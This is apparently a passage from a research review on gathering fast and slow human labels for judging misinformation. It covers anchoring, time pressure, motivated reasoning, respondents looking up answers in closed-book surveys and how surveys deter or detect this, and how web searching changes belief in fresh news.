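The published coefficients allow a rough estimate of how much anchoring hides. Each figure below is a gain in log-odds over the quick answers. The figures for discordant headlines are sums of coefficients, and are correct only if concordant headlines are the model's baseline.

| Headlines | Final answers of the same people | Answers of the one-answer group |
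|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Political, concordant | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Political, discordant | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Asking the same people twice therefore understated the gain from thinking by about a quarter on neutral headlines and slightly more on discordant ones.

Anchoring matters for any project that collects fast and slow labels from the same person. If giving the fast label pulls the slow one towards it, the fast label will seem to predict considered judgments better than it really does. Anchoring may also partly explain why ThinkAgain players so rarely changed their minds, but there is no way to tell without a group that gave only slow answers.

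Using different people for the fast and slow labels prevents anchoring, but leaves no pairs from which a system could learn how one person's quick answers relate to their considered ones. A reasonable compromise is to collect pairs from most people and only slow labels from a smaller group, then compare the two groups' slow labels. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook used the same two-response design but based their main analysis on separate groups, because anchoring can bias comparisons between one person's answers.

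### Time pressure in other samples

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested time pressure without the dots. They showed 760 Americans 32 headlines each, half of them true. One group had six seconds to judge each headline, and the other had no limit. Accuracy was 69.6% under time pressure and 72.7% without it. Because true and false headlines were equally common, discernment is twice the accuracy minus one, or about 39 points under time pressure and 45 without it.

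That confirms that time helps, but time pressure reduced accuracy on true and false headlines alike, whereas Bago and colleagues had found a change from quick to final answers only on false ones. Sultan and colleagues had removed headlines that nearly everyone judged correctly or incorrectly, which may have left more room for improvement on the true ones. Another possible reason is that their study had no memory task. The difference matters because a gain only on false headlines could mean that thinking mostly makes people better at rejecting claims, while a gain on both kinds means that it also helps them recognise true ones.

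The response times are at least as informative as the accuracies. In a pilot that Sultan and colleagues ran without a time limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds. In their main experiment, only 2% of answers in the unlimited group took more than a minute. If people in the 2020 study took about as long, most of their final answers would count as fast labels under the limit of roughly 30 seconds that Evans and colleagues proposed. These experiments measure what a few seconds of undisturbed thought add, and provide very little evidence about what ten minutes would add.

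Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) ran a more recent experiment on students' phones, reported in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. They sent 110 students at the University of Konstanz three news items a day for two weeks, taken from the German broadcaster Tagesschau or the BBC moments after publication. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a false version of each item, and the researchers randomised which version a student saw and whether the text disappeared after seven seconds. Students then rated how likely the news was to be correct on a scale from 1 to 5, with no time limit on the rating.

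Across 4,189 trials, false news scored 2.63 on average and true news 3.61. The seven-second exposure limit raised ratings of false news by 0.22 and did not significantly change those of true news. It narrowed the gap between true and false news by 0.27 points (the interaction), about a quarter of the 1.09-point gap without the limit.

This agrees with the 2020 finding on false headlines, but Shevchenko and colleagues limited the time for reading rather than for judging. Without the limit, the text stayed on the screen beside the questions. An item could include up to three sentences as well as a headline. At about four words a second, a reader gets through fewer than thirty words in seven seconds, so many students probably never reached the end. Part of the benefit of more time was that they could read more of the item. Bago and colleagues' deadline had the same effect to a lesser degree,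 because a limit set at the average reading time doesn't let slower readers finish the headline.

### Whether thinking serves partisanship

Bago and colleagues designed their study to test a view that implies slow political labels could be worse than fast ones. Its best-known advocate is Dan Kahan, whose research group set it out in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated System 2 Reasoning (MS2R)*. Kahan's group defines cultural cognition as the tendency to seek out and credit evidence in patterns that match the position of one's own cultural group. It argues that the people best at effortful reasoning are the most polarised on subjects such as climate change and gun control, because they use their skill to find support for their side and explain away opposing evidence. The Project's *Key Insight* (2016) describes people using "all of the cognitive resources at their disposal" to protect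 their identity.

In one of the group's experiments, people read a table of results from a study of gun control. Highly numerate people read the table far better than less numerate people when the numbers supported their own side, but no better when the numbers went against it. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) applied the same idea to misinformation, arguing that people accept it more readily when it affirms their identity.

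Bago and colleagues took this to predict that deliberation would raise people's belief in headlines that matched their politics and lower their belief in headlines that conflicted with them, whether or not the headlines were true. Deliberation had neither effect. People favoured their own side's headlines equally in their quick and final answers, and the interaction between political agreement and response was 0.004.

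The interval around that figure runs from −0.16 to 0.17, which is wide compared with the partisan bias of 0.21, so this study alone can't exclude a fairly large proportional change in the bias. Sultan and colleagues got a tighter estimate. In their model, the effect of ideological agreement was also 0.21, though on a different scale, and the difference in that effect with and without time pressure was 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.08). Together, the two studies make it unlikely that a few seconds of thought greatly increase partisan bias on headlines like these.

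Kahan could fairly point out that his evidence concerns people who differ in reasoning skill, and that a few extra seconds do not give anyone more of that skill. Sultan and colleagues also found a small effect in the direction he would predict. Without time pressure, partisan bias was somewhat stronger among people who scored higher on the reflection test (0.11, interval 0.01 to 0.22). Under time pressure the effect was no longer clear, although the difference between the two conditions was uncertain.

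Obviously false headlines may also be too easy a test. In *Beyond "fake news"*, Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021) accept that such headlines leave little room for motivated reasoning, so they added hyperpartisan ones, which report real events in a slanted way. Among 1,973 Americans, they found no evidence that more reflective people were more inclined to call their own side's slanted or false headlines accurate and unbiased. The study was correlational and didn't manipulate how long people thought, but its result weakens the objection.

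Climate change is the harder case for the optimistic view. Bago and colleagues, writing about conspiracy theories, describe an earlier experiment in which deliberation led people who accept the scientific consensus to rate evidence for human-caused warming more favourably, and led sceptics to rate it less favourably. They suggest that when people deliberate, they judge new claims by what they already believe. This can polarise people even if they have no wish to protect an identity. Whatever the motive, more closed-book thinking may push labels further apart on subjects where labelers start from opposed beliefs.

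### Memory, and the chance that people searched

Under a closed-book rule, people can't look anything up, but they may remember more when given more time. Someone who looks at a headline for another twenty seconds may recall reading that the story was a hoax, or that the politician in it had already left office. The reasoning gain includes such recollections, because the labeler had the information all along. A design that varies only time cannot separate remembering a fact from drawing a better conclusion from facts already in mind.

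Sultan and colleagues asked people whether they had seen or heard of each headline before. Familiarity made them much more likely to call a headline true, though this effect was slightly weaker under time pressure. People in a hurry may retrieve too little from memory to recognise the story. Sultan and colleagues note that this does not fit well with earlier research, in which recognition was very fast and had more influence under pressure, though that research used simple items such as city names. People were also worse at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines were familiar, so retrieving more from memory does not necessarily help.

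The Konstanz experiment limits how much of the gain can come from remembering the story itself. GPT-4 had just invented the false versions, and the students did not report the item as familiar or possibly familiar in 84% of false-news trials. They still judged false news better with unlimited reading time, though they could have drawn on general knowledge of the countries and people involved.

The conspiracy experiments weakly support the same conclusion. Bago and colleagues argue that deliberation may not help people who lack the relevant background knowledge, such as how Princess Diana died. Yet they found no gain in discernment for well-known conspiracy theories (0.06, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.18) and a modest gain for obscure ones (0.16, from 0.05 to 0.26), about which people should have less to remember. The comparison is imperfect because the obscure theories came with a much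 shorter deadline and a differently worded question. The gain also appeared only among people who were strongly for or against conspiracy theories in general. To isolate inference from memory, an experimenter could invent the items and supply every relevant fact.

Some participants may also have looked headlines up. Bago and colleagues report no check for this, and the final phase gave people all the time they needed. The pattern of answers suggests that searching wasn't widespread. As Ross and colleagues explain, false headlines in this line of research come from fact-checking sites and true ones from mainstream news, so a search would often have shown whether a headline was true, though searching can mislead when stories are fresh. Widespread searching should therefore have raised belief in true headlines between the quick and final answers, but belief did not rise. This evidence isn't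 conclusive, because the one-answer group did believe true discordant headlines more than people under pressure did.

Shevchenko and colleagues also don't report checking whether students looked anything up. After each rating, they revealed whether the item was true and offered a link to the original story, which students followed less than 10% of the time. Students who rarely followed a link they were given probably didn't often search for one themselves.

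Sultan and colleagues gave their participants more reason to cheat, because they paid £0.05 for every correct judgment, and they too report no check for lookups. They did discard answers that took more than a minute when there was no time limit, which would have removed the slower searches. An accuracy of 72.7% is also far too low for a group that habitually looked things up. But unlimited time raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. If searching always gave the right answer, and people would otherwise have been right about 70% of the time, looking up one headline in ten would have been enough to produce that gain.

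## How closed-book rules are broken and enforced

Survey researchers have measured how often people look up answers they are supposed to give from memory. Online surveys often test political knowledge, for instance by asking how long a US senator's term is, and lookups can make the results a less accurate measure of what people remember. Anyone with a second browser tab can find the answer in about half a minute. Closed-book labelers who work at home can also look things up without anyone seeing.

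### How many people look things up

The simplest way to find out whether people got help with their answers is to ask them. Clifford and Jerit (2016), in *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, did this in ten samples, right after the test questions, with wording that made it easy to confess. Between 24% and 41% of students admitted getting help, as did 14% of a national sample from the polling company YouGov, but only 4% to 7% of workers on Mechanical Turk. Nobody had told these people not to search, so these are admission rates for surveys that leave the rule unstated.

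Clifford and Jerit explain the gap by noting that a Mechanical Turk worker who spends a minute searching loses a minute of paid work, while a student loses almost nothing. Students of politics may also care more about feeling knowledgeable. Psychologists call the relevant tendency self-deceptive enhancement, an honest but overly flattering view of oneself. Someone who finds an answer online and feels they more or less knew it already may not think they cheated.

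Other people who look up answers deny it. A catch question can detect them by asking for a fact so obscure that a correct answer almost certainly came from a search. DeBell, in *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, asked for the year the Supreme Court decided Geer v. Connecticut, a case that even most lawyers don't know, and compared the answers with people's own reports of lookups. Self-reports were less reliable when a closed-book rule was in force. In a survey of 3,000 Americans, 75% of those caught by the question admitted the lookup if they had not been told to avoid lookups, and 56% if they had.

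Catch questions also suggest a higher rate of looking up answers on Mechanical Turk than 4–7%. DeBell cites a 2017 study by Motta, Callaghan and Smith in which 25% of workers looked up catch questions when nobody had asked them not to. Lying probably explains some of the difference, since workers may fear for their pay. The catch questions may also raise the rate themselves, because people search more when they don't know the answer, and nobody knows these answers. Clifford and Jerit defend the low figure by noting that a promise not to search did not lower workers' scores. But that test had only 300 workers and four questions, so it could easily have missed a modest drop.

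### Requests, promises and reminders

The obvious way to discourage searching is to ask people not to do it. A researcher can strengthen the request by giving a reason, setting a time limit, or asking for a promise. For the promise, respondents must click yes or no to "Will you answer the following questions without help from outside sources?" The table gives the share of people who looked something up, with and without each measure.

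| Countermeasure | People | Evidence | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 84 students | Admissions | 24% | 18% |
| Request with a reason | 845 students | Admissions | 41% | 22% |
| Request and 30-second limit | 845 students | Admissions | 41% | 16% |
| Request and promise | 845 students | Admissions | 41% | 10% |
| Request and 30-second limit | 1,000 YouGov panelists | Admissions | 14% | 8% |
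| Request and promise | 1,000 YouGov panelists | Admissions | 14% | 6% |
| Request that warns of catch questions | 1,556 online panelists | Catch question | 18% | 6% |

DeBell ran the experiment with the catch question, and Clifford and Jerit ran all the others in the table. The numbers of people are for whole samples, which the researchers divided among the conditions. Clifford and Jerit recommend asking for a promise, and participants' admissions of searching seem to support them. The scores are less clear evidence. Students in the control group averaged 5.1 correct answers out of 8, compared with 4.5 for those who read the request with a reason and 4.4 for those asked for a promise. If the promise had really left fewer than half as many students searching as the request did, the last two scores would probably differ by more. People who have just promised not to search may instead be more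 reluctant to admit that they did.

DeBell found similar results using catch questions. Adding a promise to his request not to look up answers reduced lookups from 5.6% to 1.9% on one question, but made no reliable difference in two other tests. Nearly everyone makes the promise when asked (95% and 99% in his two studies), so it doesn't identify who will break it.

He also tried adaptive feedback. When people answered a catch question correctly, he asked whether they had looked it up, told them to stop, and assured them that they would see the right answers later. Feedback alone cut lookups on the next catch question from 23.5% to 13.4%, but an instruction at the start worked better (7%). The instruction, promise and feedback together lowered the rate to 3%, though only one study tested the combination.

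These measures have only small drawbacks. Among the YouGov panelists, neither the promise nor the timer made people less willing to take another survey. Feedback is a little harder to use, because it needs at least one catch question and works only after someone has broken the rule. DeBell separately tested an offer to reveal the answers afterwards and found no clear effect (8.8% against 10.8%), which is mildly discouraging for projects that hope to keep volunteers honest by promising them feedback on their accuracy.

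### Detecting when someone leaves the page

A survey page can include a short script that runs whenever the page stops being the active window. The script records the time and the question on the screen, and can show a message asking the person not to search. Its main advantage over confessions and catch questions, as YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* points out, is that it shows which answers to distrust.

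PageFocus is the best-known script of this kind. Its developers tested it by giving 301 people questions that were hard to answer but easy to look up, and inviting half of them to look up the answers. The script rarely missed someone who left the page or flagged someone who stayed, and its pop-up message reduced cheating. *Looking up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions in Web Surveys* used a similar script to estimate that about 30% of respondents looked up answers. The share varied with whether they used a computer or a phone and whether they typed their answers or chose from a list.

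A script that records when workers leave the page can't distinguish a search from a glance at an email. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports both page-leaving and admitted searches for Mechanical Turk workers who had been asked not to search, and the correlation between the two was only 0.15. Some of the admissions may be unreliable too. Workers who admitted more searching did worse on a test of understanding sentences (a correlation of −0.39), as would happen if careless people clicked "yes" without reading. Such carelessness might also explain why people in Clifford and Jerit's YouGov sample who admitted getting help scored lower than the others. *How to Detect and Influence Looking Up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions* (Gummer, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) compared admissions and page-leaving with a measure that combined them,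 which seems sensible when each misses cases that the other finds.

The more serious gap is the use of a second device, since someone can read the question on a laptop and type it into a phone without leaving the page.

### Time limits, rewards and supervision

A time limit is supposed to end the question before a search can finish. DeBell cites an earlier study of his in which most lookups took 33 to 37 seconds, so the one-minute limits that some surveys use would stop few of them. A 30-second limit stops more lookups but also hurts honest people. In the student experiment, the timed group scored slightly lower than the group that made the promise (4.3 against 4.4), even though more of the timed group admitted searching. Clifford and Jerit suspect that some people ran out of time to recall answers they knew. They also found that knowledge scores were better predictors of how many considerations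 people could list on gun control and health care when people had made the promise than when they were timed.

Time limits are useful for enforcing a closed-book rule only when collecting fast labels. A fast label takes up to about thirty seconds, so any limit short enough to prevent searching on a slow label would also prevent the thinking that the experimenter wants to measure.

Removing rewards for accuracy takes away one reason to cheat. The developers of PageFocus offered 510 participants either money for top scores, a lottery unrelated to performance, or nothing. People left the page more often when top scores earned money, but only on questions they could look up and not on a reasoning task with abstract patterns, which no search engine could solve. Experimenters who need to pay for effort can therefore do so fairly safely on items whose answers can't be looked up.

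On other items, a reward can improve scores in a way that looks like thinking. DeBell cites a 2008 experiment in which Prior and Lupia paid people a dollar for each correct answer and allowed a minute per question. The paid group got more right than the unpaid group, which seemed to show that motivated people search their memories harder. DeBell objects that the money may have motivated them to search the web. But without rewards, people may not try at all. This dilemma led the ThinkAgain team to switch from paid workers to volunteers.

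Supervision is the strictest measure and the most expensive. An experimenter brings people into a laboratory, or records them on camera and has someone watch the recordings. Paying someone to watch each ten-minute label being made could double the label's cost. In an earlier experiment, Clifford and Jerit randomly assigned students to take a survey in a laboratory or online, and 1% of the laboratory group admitted browsing the web, compared with 11% of the online group. Some people cheat even when supervised. According to *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, 3 of 74 people (4%) who took an intelligence test on video clearly cheated. One photographed the screen with a phone that was visible only when it rose briefly above the desk, so others may have escaped notice. Supervised people took about as long on the test as unsupervised people, which suggests that supervision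 didn't rush them.

DeBell also had some success with questions that are hard to look up. When he showed a photograph of an obscure official instead of giving the name, correct answers to this catch question fell from about 10% to 1% or less in two studies. Few labeling tasks can replace their text with a photograph, but a researcher can invent the items, as the Konstanz team did with its false news.

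### What hidden lookups do to the reasoning gain

Let q be the share of slow closed-book answers that people secretly looked up, and let d be the improvement in accuracy that the lookup brought to those answers. If nobody had time to search in the fast condition, then

apparent reasoning gain = true reasoning gain + q × d

If people looked up 20% of the slow closed-book answers and this made those answers 30 points more accurate, 6 points of the apparent gain from thinking (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06) would come from information instead. The measured gain from information would be 6 points too low, because it is calculated relative to the slow closed-book score.

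In the first section's invented accuracies, with time added first, thinking accounted for 0.06 of the gain and information for 0.12. If hidden lookups raised the slow closed-book score from 0.66 to 0.72, thinking would seem to account for 0.12 and information for 0.06, the reverse of the correct split. The total gain would still be 0.18, so the error would not show in the total.

An experimenter can't find d by comparing looked-up answers with the rest, because people look up what they don't know. Suppose people looked up a fifth of the answers, which raised the accuracy of those answers from 50% to 80%, and got 70% of the others right without help. Then d is 30 points, but the comparison gives only 10. Multiplying 10 points by 20% would put the contamination at 2 points instead of 6.

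Deleting suspicious answers doesn't repair the data. With a perfect detector, the experimenter would remove the fifth of answers that were looked up, and the rest would be 70% correct. The true closed-book accuracy is 66%, because it includes the hard questions that people looked up. If the detector found only 56% of the lookups, the same share that people admitted to in DeBell's survey, the remaining answers would be 71% correct, barely below the 72% with every lookup included. Preventing lookups is therefore much more useful than detecting them. An experimenter who has fast answers from the same people can also delete their fast answers to the looked-up questions, but then learns only how much thinking helps on questions that people felt no need to look up.

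Random assignment gives a better estimate of d. In two experiments with 1,170 and 880 people, Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) asked some students to promise not to search and told others that searching was fine.

| | Promise | Searching allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Searched, first experiment | 20% | 69% |
| Correct answers out of 6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Searched, second experiment | 22% | 72% |
| Correct answers out of 10 | 4.6 | 6.5 |

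Permission to search raised the first group's average by 1.2 correct answers, but only about half of the students searched because of it. Dividing 1.2 by the difference in search rates, 0.49, gives roughly 2.4 extra correct answers per searcher, or 40 points. In the second experiment, Smith and colleagues estimated the effect at 3.7 answers, or 37 points. The 30 points in the invented example are therefore modest, at least for factual questions with short answers. If the students who searched despite being asked not to gained as much as those who searched with permission, lookups added about 8 points to the "closed-book" score in each experiment.

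These rates are shares of people who cheated, not shares of answers that were looked up. Researchers who tracked browsing in a German online panel found that 23% of respondents cheated on at least one question, but between 0% and 12% cheated on any single question. Multiplying the share of people who cheated by the gain on one looked-up answer would therefore overstate the contamination. This problem doesn't affect the 8-point figure, because both numbers used to calculate it refer to people and their scores on the whole test.

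Lookups also make labels depend more on the labeler's effort. Among students allowed to search, those who put more effort into the rest of the survey scored clearly higher, while effort made almost no difference among those asked to promise not to search. A system trained on labels contaminated by lookups may partly learn which labelers are diligent.

### When the forbidden source can reason

Clifford and Jerit, Smith and colleagues, and DeBell all collected their data before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their lookup rates are therefore weak evidence of how many paid labelers now consult a language model, and several of their countermeasures were designed for people who cheat with a search engine.

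A labeler who uses a search engine still has to do some of the work. In ThinkAgain's estimation game, a player could look up the population of Moscow but had to find the angle between the clock hands and multiply. A language model can return the finished comparison. When a labeler copies it, the improvement q × d, which gets mixed into the reasoning gain, includes the model's reasoning as well as outside information. No subtraction can then recover how much the person would have gained by thinking, and a developer who trains a system on such labels is teaching it to predict another model's answers.

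Cheating may also contaminate the fast labels. Seven seconds is too short to give a chatbot a headline and read its reply, but thirty seconds may be enough. If cheating is equally common and equally helpful at both speeds, it cancels out of the difference between them, and the apparent gain from reasoning may even be too small. Chatbot help can also make labels worse. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT did worse than people with no help.

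Scripts that detect when a labeler leaves the page can't detect a search or a chatbot on a phone, and the labeler can now photograph the screen instead of typing the question. Items that are safe from search engines, such as the abstract patterns in the PageFocus test, aren't necessarily safe from a model that accepts pictures. Catch questions about obscure facts still work if the model can answer them. If it can't, the researcher could use a question that popular models get wrong in the same unusual way, though someone would have to check this again with every new model. The promise labelers make should also name chatbots, because someone who uses one all day to tidy up sentences may not think of it when they read "outside sources like the Internet".

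A small supervised sample would help measure cheating, whichever tool people use. The experimenter randomly assigns some labelers to work under observation, with the same items and time limit, and compares their accuracy with that of the people working at home. The difference estimates q × d without the experimenter knowing who cheated or how, provided that observation doesn't change how well people think. To reliably detect a contamination of 6 points at accuracies around 70%, the experimenter would need over 900 answers in each group, and more if each person gives many of them. At ten minutes an answer, that is about 150 hours of supervised work.

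## Searching the web to judge fresh news

An open-book rule needs no policing, and experiments by Smith and colleagues showed that lookups help with settled facts. Fresh news is harder to check because reliable sources may not have covered it yet. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested how searching changes people's judgments of such news, using five experiments with American adults between November 2019 and November 2021. In all five, searching made people more likely to rate false articles as true.

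### Articles and their reference labels

Each day, the team picked the most popular new article from each of five groups of news sites. Two groups were mainstream (one liberal, one conservative) and three were low-quality (liberal, conservative, and without a clear leaning). Participants read the articles on the original sites, within 48 hours of publication in studies 1 and 2 and within 72 hours in studies 4 and 5. They rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as one they could not determine, and also rated it on a seven-point scale.

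Fact-checking organisations often take days or weeks to publish a verdict, and they never check most false stories. The team therefore paid six professional fact-checkers from national news organisations $10 per article and used their most common verdict as the reference label. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters) of 0.42.

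Some of the participants' "errors" may therefore be reasonable disagreements. The team repeated the analysis using only false articles whose label would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. Searching still raised belief in these articles, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies analysed this way. Using fewer articles makes any effect harder to detect, but the effect also weakened as the fact-checkers agreed more strongly that an article was false. Searching apparently did the most harm on articles that professionals also found difficult, and these are the articles for which a project most needs slow labels.

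### What happened when people searched

The team asked people in the search condition to look for evidence from another source, report the keywords they used and paste a link to the best evidence. If they found nothing from a source they trusted, they were to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". This instruction might steer people towards bad pages, but the team found similar effects in a sixth experiment that varied the wording and left out some of the instructions.

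Studies 1 and 5 compared separate groups, one encouraged to search and one not. In studies 2, 3 and 4, each person judged an article, then searched and judged it again. Study 3 used the same articles as study 2 several months later, when more fact-checks might have been available. Study 4 used only articles about Covid-19.

The table shows how much searching changed the probability that people rated an item true. The last column gives the change in discernment, which is the change for true items minus the change for false ones.

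| Study | Comparison | False items | True items | Discernment (arithmetic, no intervals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between groups | +0.057 | +0.072 | +0.015 |
| 2 | Before and after | +0.071 | +0.021 (not significant) | −0.050 |
| 3 | Before and after | +0.066 | +0.047 | −0.019 |
| 4 | Before and after | +0.067 | +0.030 (not significant) | −0.037 |
| 5 | Between groups | +0.107 | +0.150 | +0.043 |

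Discernment rose in both studies that compared groups and fell in all three that compared each person before and after searching. In a rough check based on the published p-values, which treats the estimates for true and false items as independent, only the fall in study 2 is more than two standard errors from zero. The evidence that searching raised belief in false articles is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changed discernment.

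Whether searching helps a labeling project also depends on how many of its items are true. Let π be the share of true items, and let ΔT and ΔF be the changes in the table for true and false items. For each item labeled, searching adds π × ΔT correct ratings of "true" and (1 − π) × ΔF mistaken ones. The two are equal when

π = ΔF / (ΔT + ΔF)

which is 0.42 with the estimates from study 5 and 0.77 with those from study 2. If half the items are true, searching therefore adds more correct "true" ratings than mistaken ones on the study 5 figures, but more mistaken ones on the study 2 figures. Aslett and colleagues point out that people's ordinary online reading contains far more true news than false, which makes searching look better in daily life than in a dataset collected to train a misinformation detector.

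It isn't clear why the two designs gave different results for discernment. People may have had little room to improve on true articles from mainstream sources, because 65% to 80% of those not asked to search already rated them true. Searching raised belief in these articles by 0.045 in study 1 and 0.091 in study 5, but had no reliable effect in the before-and-after studies. It raised belief in true articles from low-quality sources in every study, by 0.08 to 0.23. Anchoring on the first answer might explain the smaller gains on true articles in the before-and-after studies, but it should have reduced the changes on false articles too. Those changes were about as large as in study 1.

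In study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly judged a false article switched to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article switched to "false or misleading". Nobody in the study judged an article twice without being asked to search, so some of the switching may come from reconsidering the article. But reconsidering probably doesn't explain the rise in belief, since Bago and colleagues found that people believed false headlines less after reconsidering them without looking anything up.

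The three-way question exaggerates the harm if searching mainly helps undecided people decide. The main analysis counts "could not determine" together with "false or misleading", so the share of "true" ratings can rise even if the share of "false" ratings also rises. The seven-point scale partly eases this concern, because ratings of false articles moved towards "true" by about a quarter of a point in studies 2, 3 and 4. But the movement was smaller and not statistically significant in studies 1 and 5, so the between-group evidence of harm depends more heavily on how the team asked the question.

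None of the five studies isolates the information gain, SO − SC, because the searchers had extra time as well as extra sources, and the team never told the comparison groups not to search. In an exploratory analysis, people in those groups who chose to search were also more likely to believe false articles. The estimates are closest to the total gain from time and access together. If the extra time to think made people more sceptical of false articles, the pages they found must have increased belief in those articles by more than the table shows.

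Study 5 had the largest effects, perhaps because people had to search to receive full payment, but it also had the most uneven dropout. The team asked everyone to install a browser plug-in, and the search group's version made them wait five seconds on each results page. In that group, 62% dropped out, compared with 20% in the other. Those who finished were similar in the characteristics the team measured, but they may have differed in others, such as patience.

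### Data voids and the wording of a query

Aslett and colleagues attribute the effect to data voids, a term from a 2019 report by Golebiewski and boyd. A data void is a topic or phrase for which a search engine can find little credible material, so unreliable pages fill the results. Publishers of false stories can create one by repeating a distinctive phrase that no reputable outlet uses and by copying each other's articles.

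In study 5, the plug-in recorded the first ten Google results for each search. The team counted a site as unreliable if NewsGuard, a company whose journalists grade news sites from 0 to 100, scored it below 60. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of those queries returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of this gap exists only because a pasted headline tends to return the article it came from. With the original article excluded, the figures were 57% and 18%.

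One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of those with "famine" but without "engineered" before it did. A reputable newspaper might report on food shortages but would hardly call them engineered, so a searcher who borrows the phrase mostly finds pages by people who believe the claim.

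Copied headlines and addresses can explain only part of the problem, since they made up about 9% of queries. Out of every 100 queries, about 26 returned an unreliable source, of which about 7 were copies (9 × 0.77) and about 19 were not (91 × 0.21). Nearly three quarters of the queries with unreliable results were therefore not copies, although some may have borrowed a telling phrase, as in the famine example.

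The team also compared searchers by the quality of their results. Those who saw at least 10% unreliable sites believed false articles more than the comparison group did, while those who saw only very reliable sites believed them about as much as the comparison group. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that bad results caused the false beliefs. The team randomly assigned people to search or not, but the quality of the results depended partly on what each person typed. Someone who already believed in an engineered famine may have been more likely to type those words, and would have believed the article whatever Google returned. People with lower digital literacy were also more likely to paste in headlines, and they might have been easier to fool even without searching. To establish the cause, an experimenter would have to assign good and bad results at random.

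Repetition is another possible explanation. *Althea* (2026), which introduces a tool for AI-assisted fact-checking, notes that merely encountering a false claim makes people rate it as more accurate later. Someone who searches for a headline may see the same claim in several results, and it may start to seem familiar even if none of the pages offers evidence.

### Attempts to improve the search

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the queries from study 5. Of 765 queries about misleading articles that ended in a clear verdict, 46% led to the wrong one. Successful searches involved more queries on average (1.82 compared with 1.53) and returned sites with higher NewsGuard scores (87 compared with 83). The wording of unsuccessful queries overlapped more with the headline. The team concludes that how people search matters more than whether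 they search. The data support the view that how people search matters, but they can't show that it matters more than whether people search, because everyone in the analysis had searched.

The team then tried to change people's search habits with tips. It gave 200 people one fresh false article each and a search page that showed either no tip or one of four. The tips recommended using one's own words, reading the article's first paragraph carefully, reading all the search results before writing a query, or making several queries. They had no significant effect on the quality of the search results. Of the people advised to read all the results, 78% recognised the article as false, compared with 60% of those without a tip and 51% to 57% in the other three groups. The 78% may well be luck, because each group had only about 40 people and the team had not planned to test this outcome.

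Participants in every group averaged fewer than 1.5 queries, and the whole study took about seven minutes. A project that needs slow open-book labels can't assume that a search box and a good tip will produce much research. Although participants had a search engine and most groups also got a tip, 31% of participants believed the false article and another 10% could not decide.

### Searches that corrected false beliefs

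Searching has also made people more accurate. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) asked people in Japan about the false claim that Korean residents (Zainichi Koreans) make up more than 20% of welfare recipients. The share is about 1.7%, according to government figures. One group spent five to ten minutes looking up this claim, while a control group looked up an unrelated claim about online shopping. Afterwards, 25.6% of the first group believed the welfare claim, compared with 37.9% of the control group.

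Among people who disliked South Korea, 26% believed the claim with the relevant search and 50% without it. The researchers had expected these people to find support for what they already thought. In a second experiment with 2,189 people, searching again reduced belief, most of all (by 15 points) in a group told to look for information they would find agreeable. Searching also tended to make people feel colder towards Koreans, even though fewer of them believed the claim.

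The control group here spent comparable time at a search engine, unlike the people who did not search in study 1, but not on the welfare claim. The result therefore still combines the effects of thinking about the claim and finding information on it. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested only one claim, which was false, so the result can't show whether searching improved discernment or just made people more inclined to answer "false".

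In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, Kessler and Humprecht (2023) tracked the eye movements of about 105 people in a Zurich laboratory who watched a misleading video about Covid-19 vaccines and then searched the web for as long as they liked. On average, they took 17 minutes and entered about six queries. Many of their queries about vaccination concerned negative topics such as deaths or side effects, but only about 8% of the pages they viewed contained completely false claims. The videos' credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on a five-point scale. Searching may not have caused the fall, because there was no comparison group that didn't search. Also, 87% of the participants were already vaccinated and probably inclined to distrust the videos.

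*Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news* (Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the measured effect of searching depends on the choice of items. In the study, 183 students in Switzerland and Italy judged social media posts before and after searching. The true posts sounded unlikely, and one was about the torture of prisoners with the children's song "Baby Shark". Before searching, the students accepted about 19% of the true posts and 4% of the false ones. Afterwards, they accepted 88% and 20%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, therefore rose from about 15 points to 68. The study used a before-and-after design, as did the three in which Aslett and colleagues found apparent falls in discernment.

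The rise in belief in false posts was not statistically significant overall, but students became significantly worse at judging a post about coconut oil as a defence against Covid-19. Students chose whether to search, and Bouleimen and colleagues analysed only those who did, on average 39% of the students who worked on each item. The gain on true posts is probably too large for self-selection to explain all of it, but students less willing to search might have gained less.

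In Study 3, searching raised belief in the same false articles by almost as much several months later as in the first 48 hours, so a claim's age alone doesn't determine whether searching corrects or misleads people. Whether a reliable source has addressed the claim may matter more. A ministry had published the Japanese welfare figures, whereas many minor false stories are never fact-checked. Searching doesn't always mislead people about fresh news either, since at least one other experiment found that raters' own research improved their judgments of news articles.

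### When an AI system does the searching

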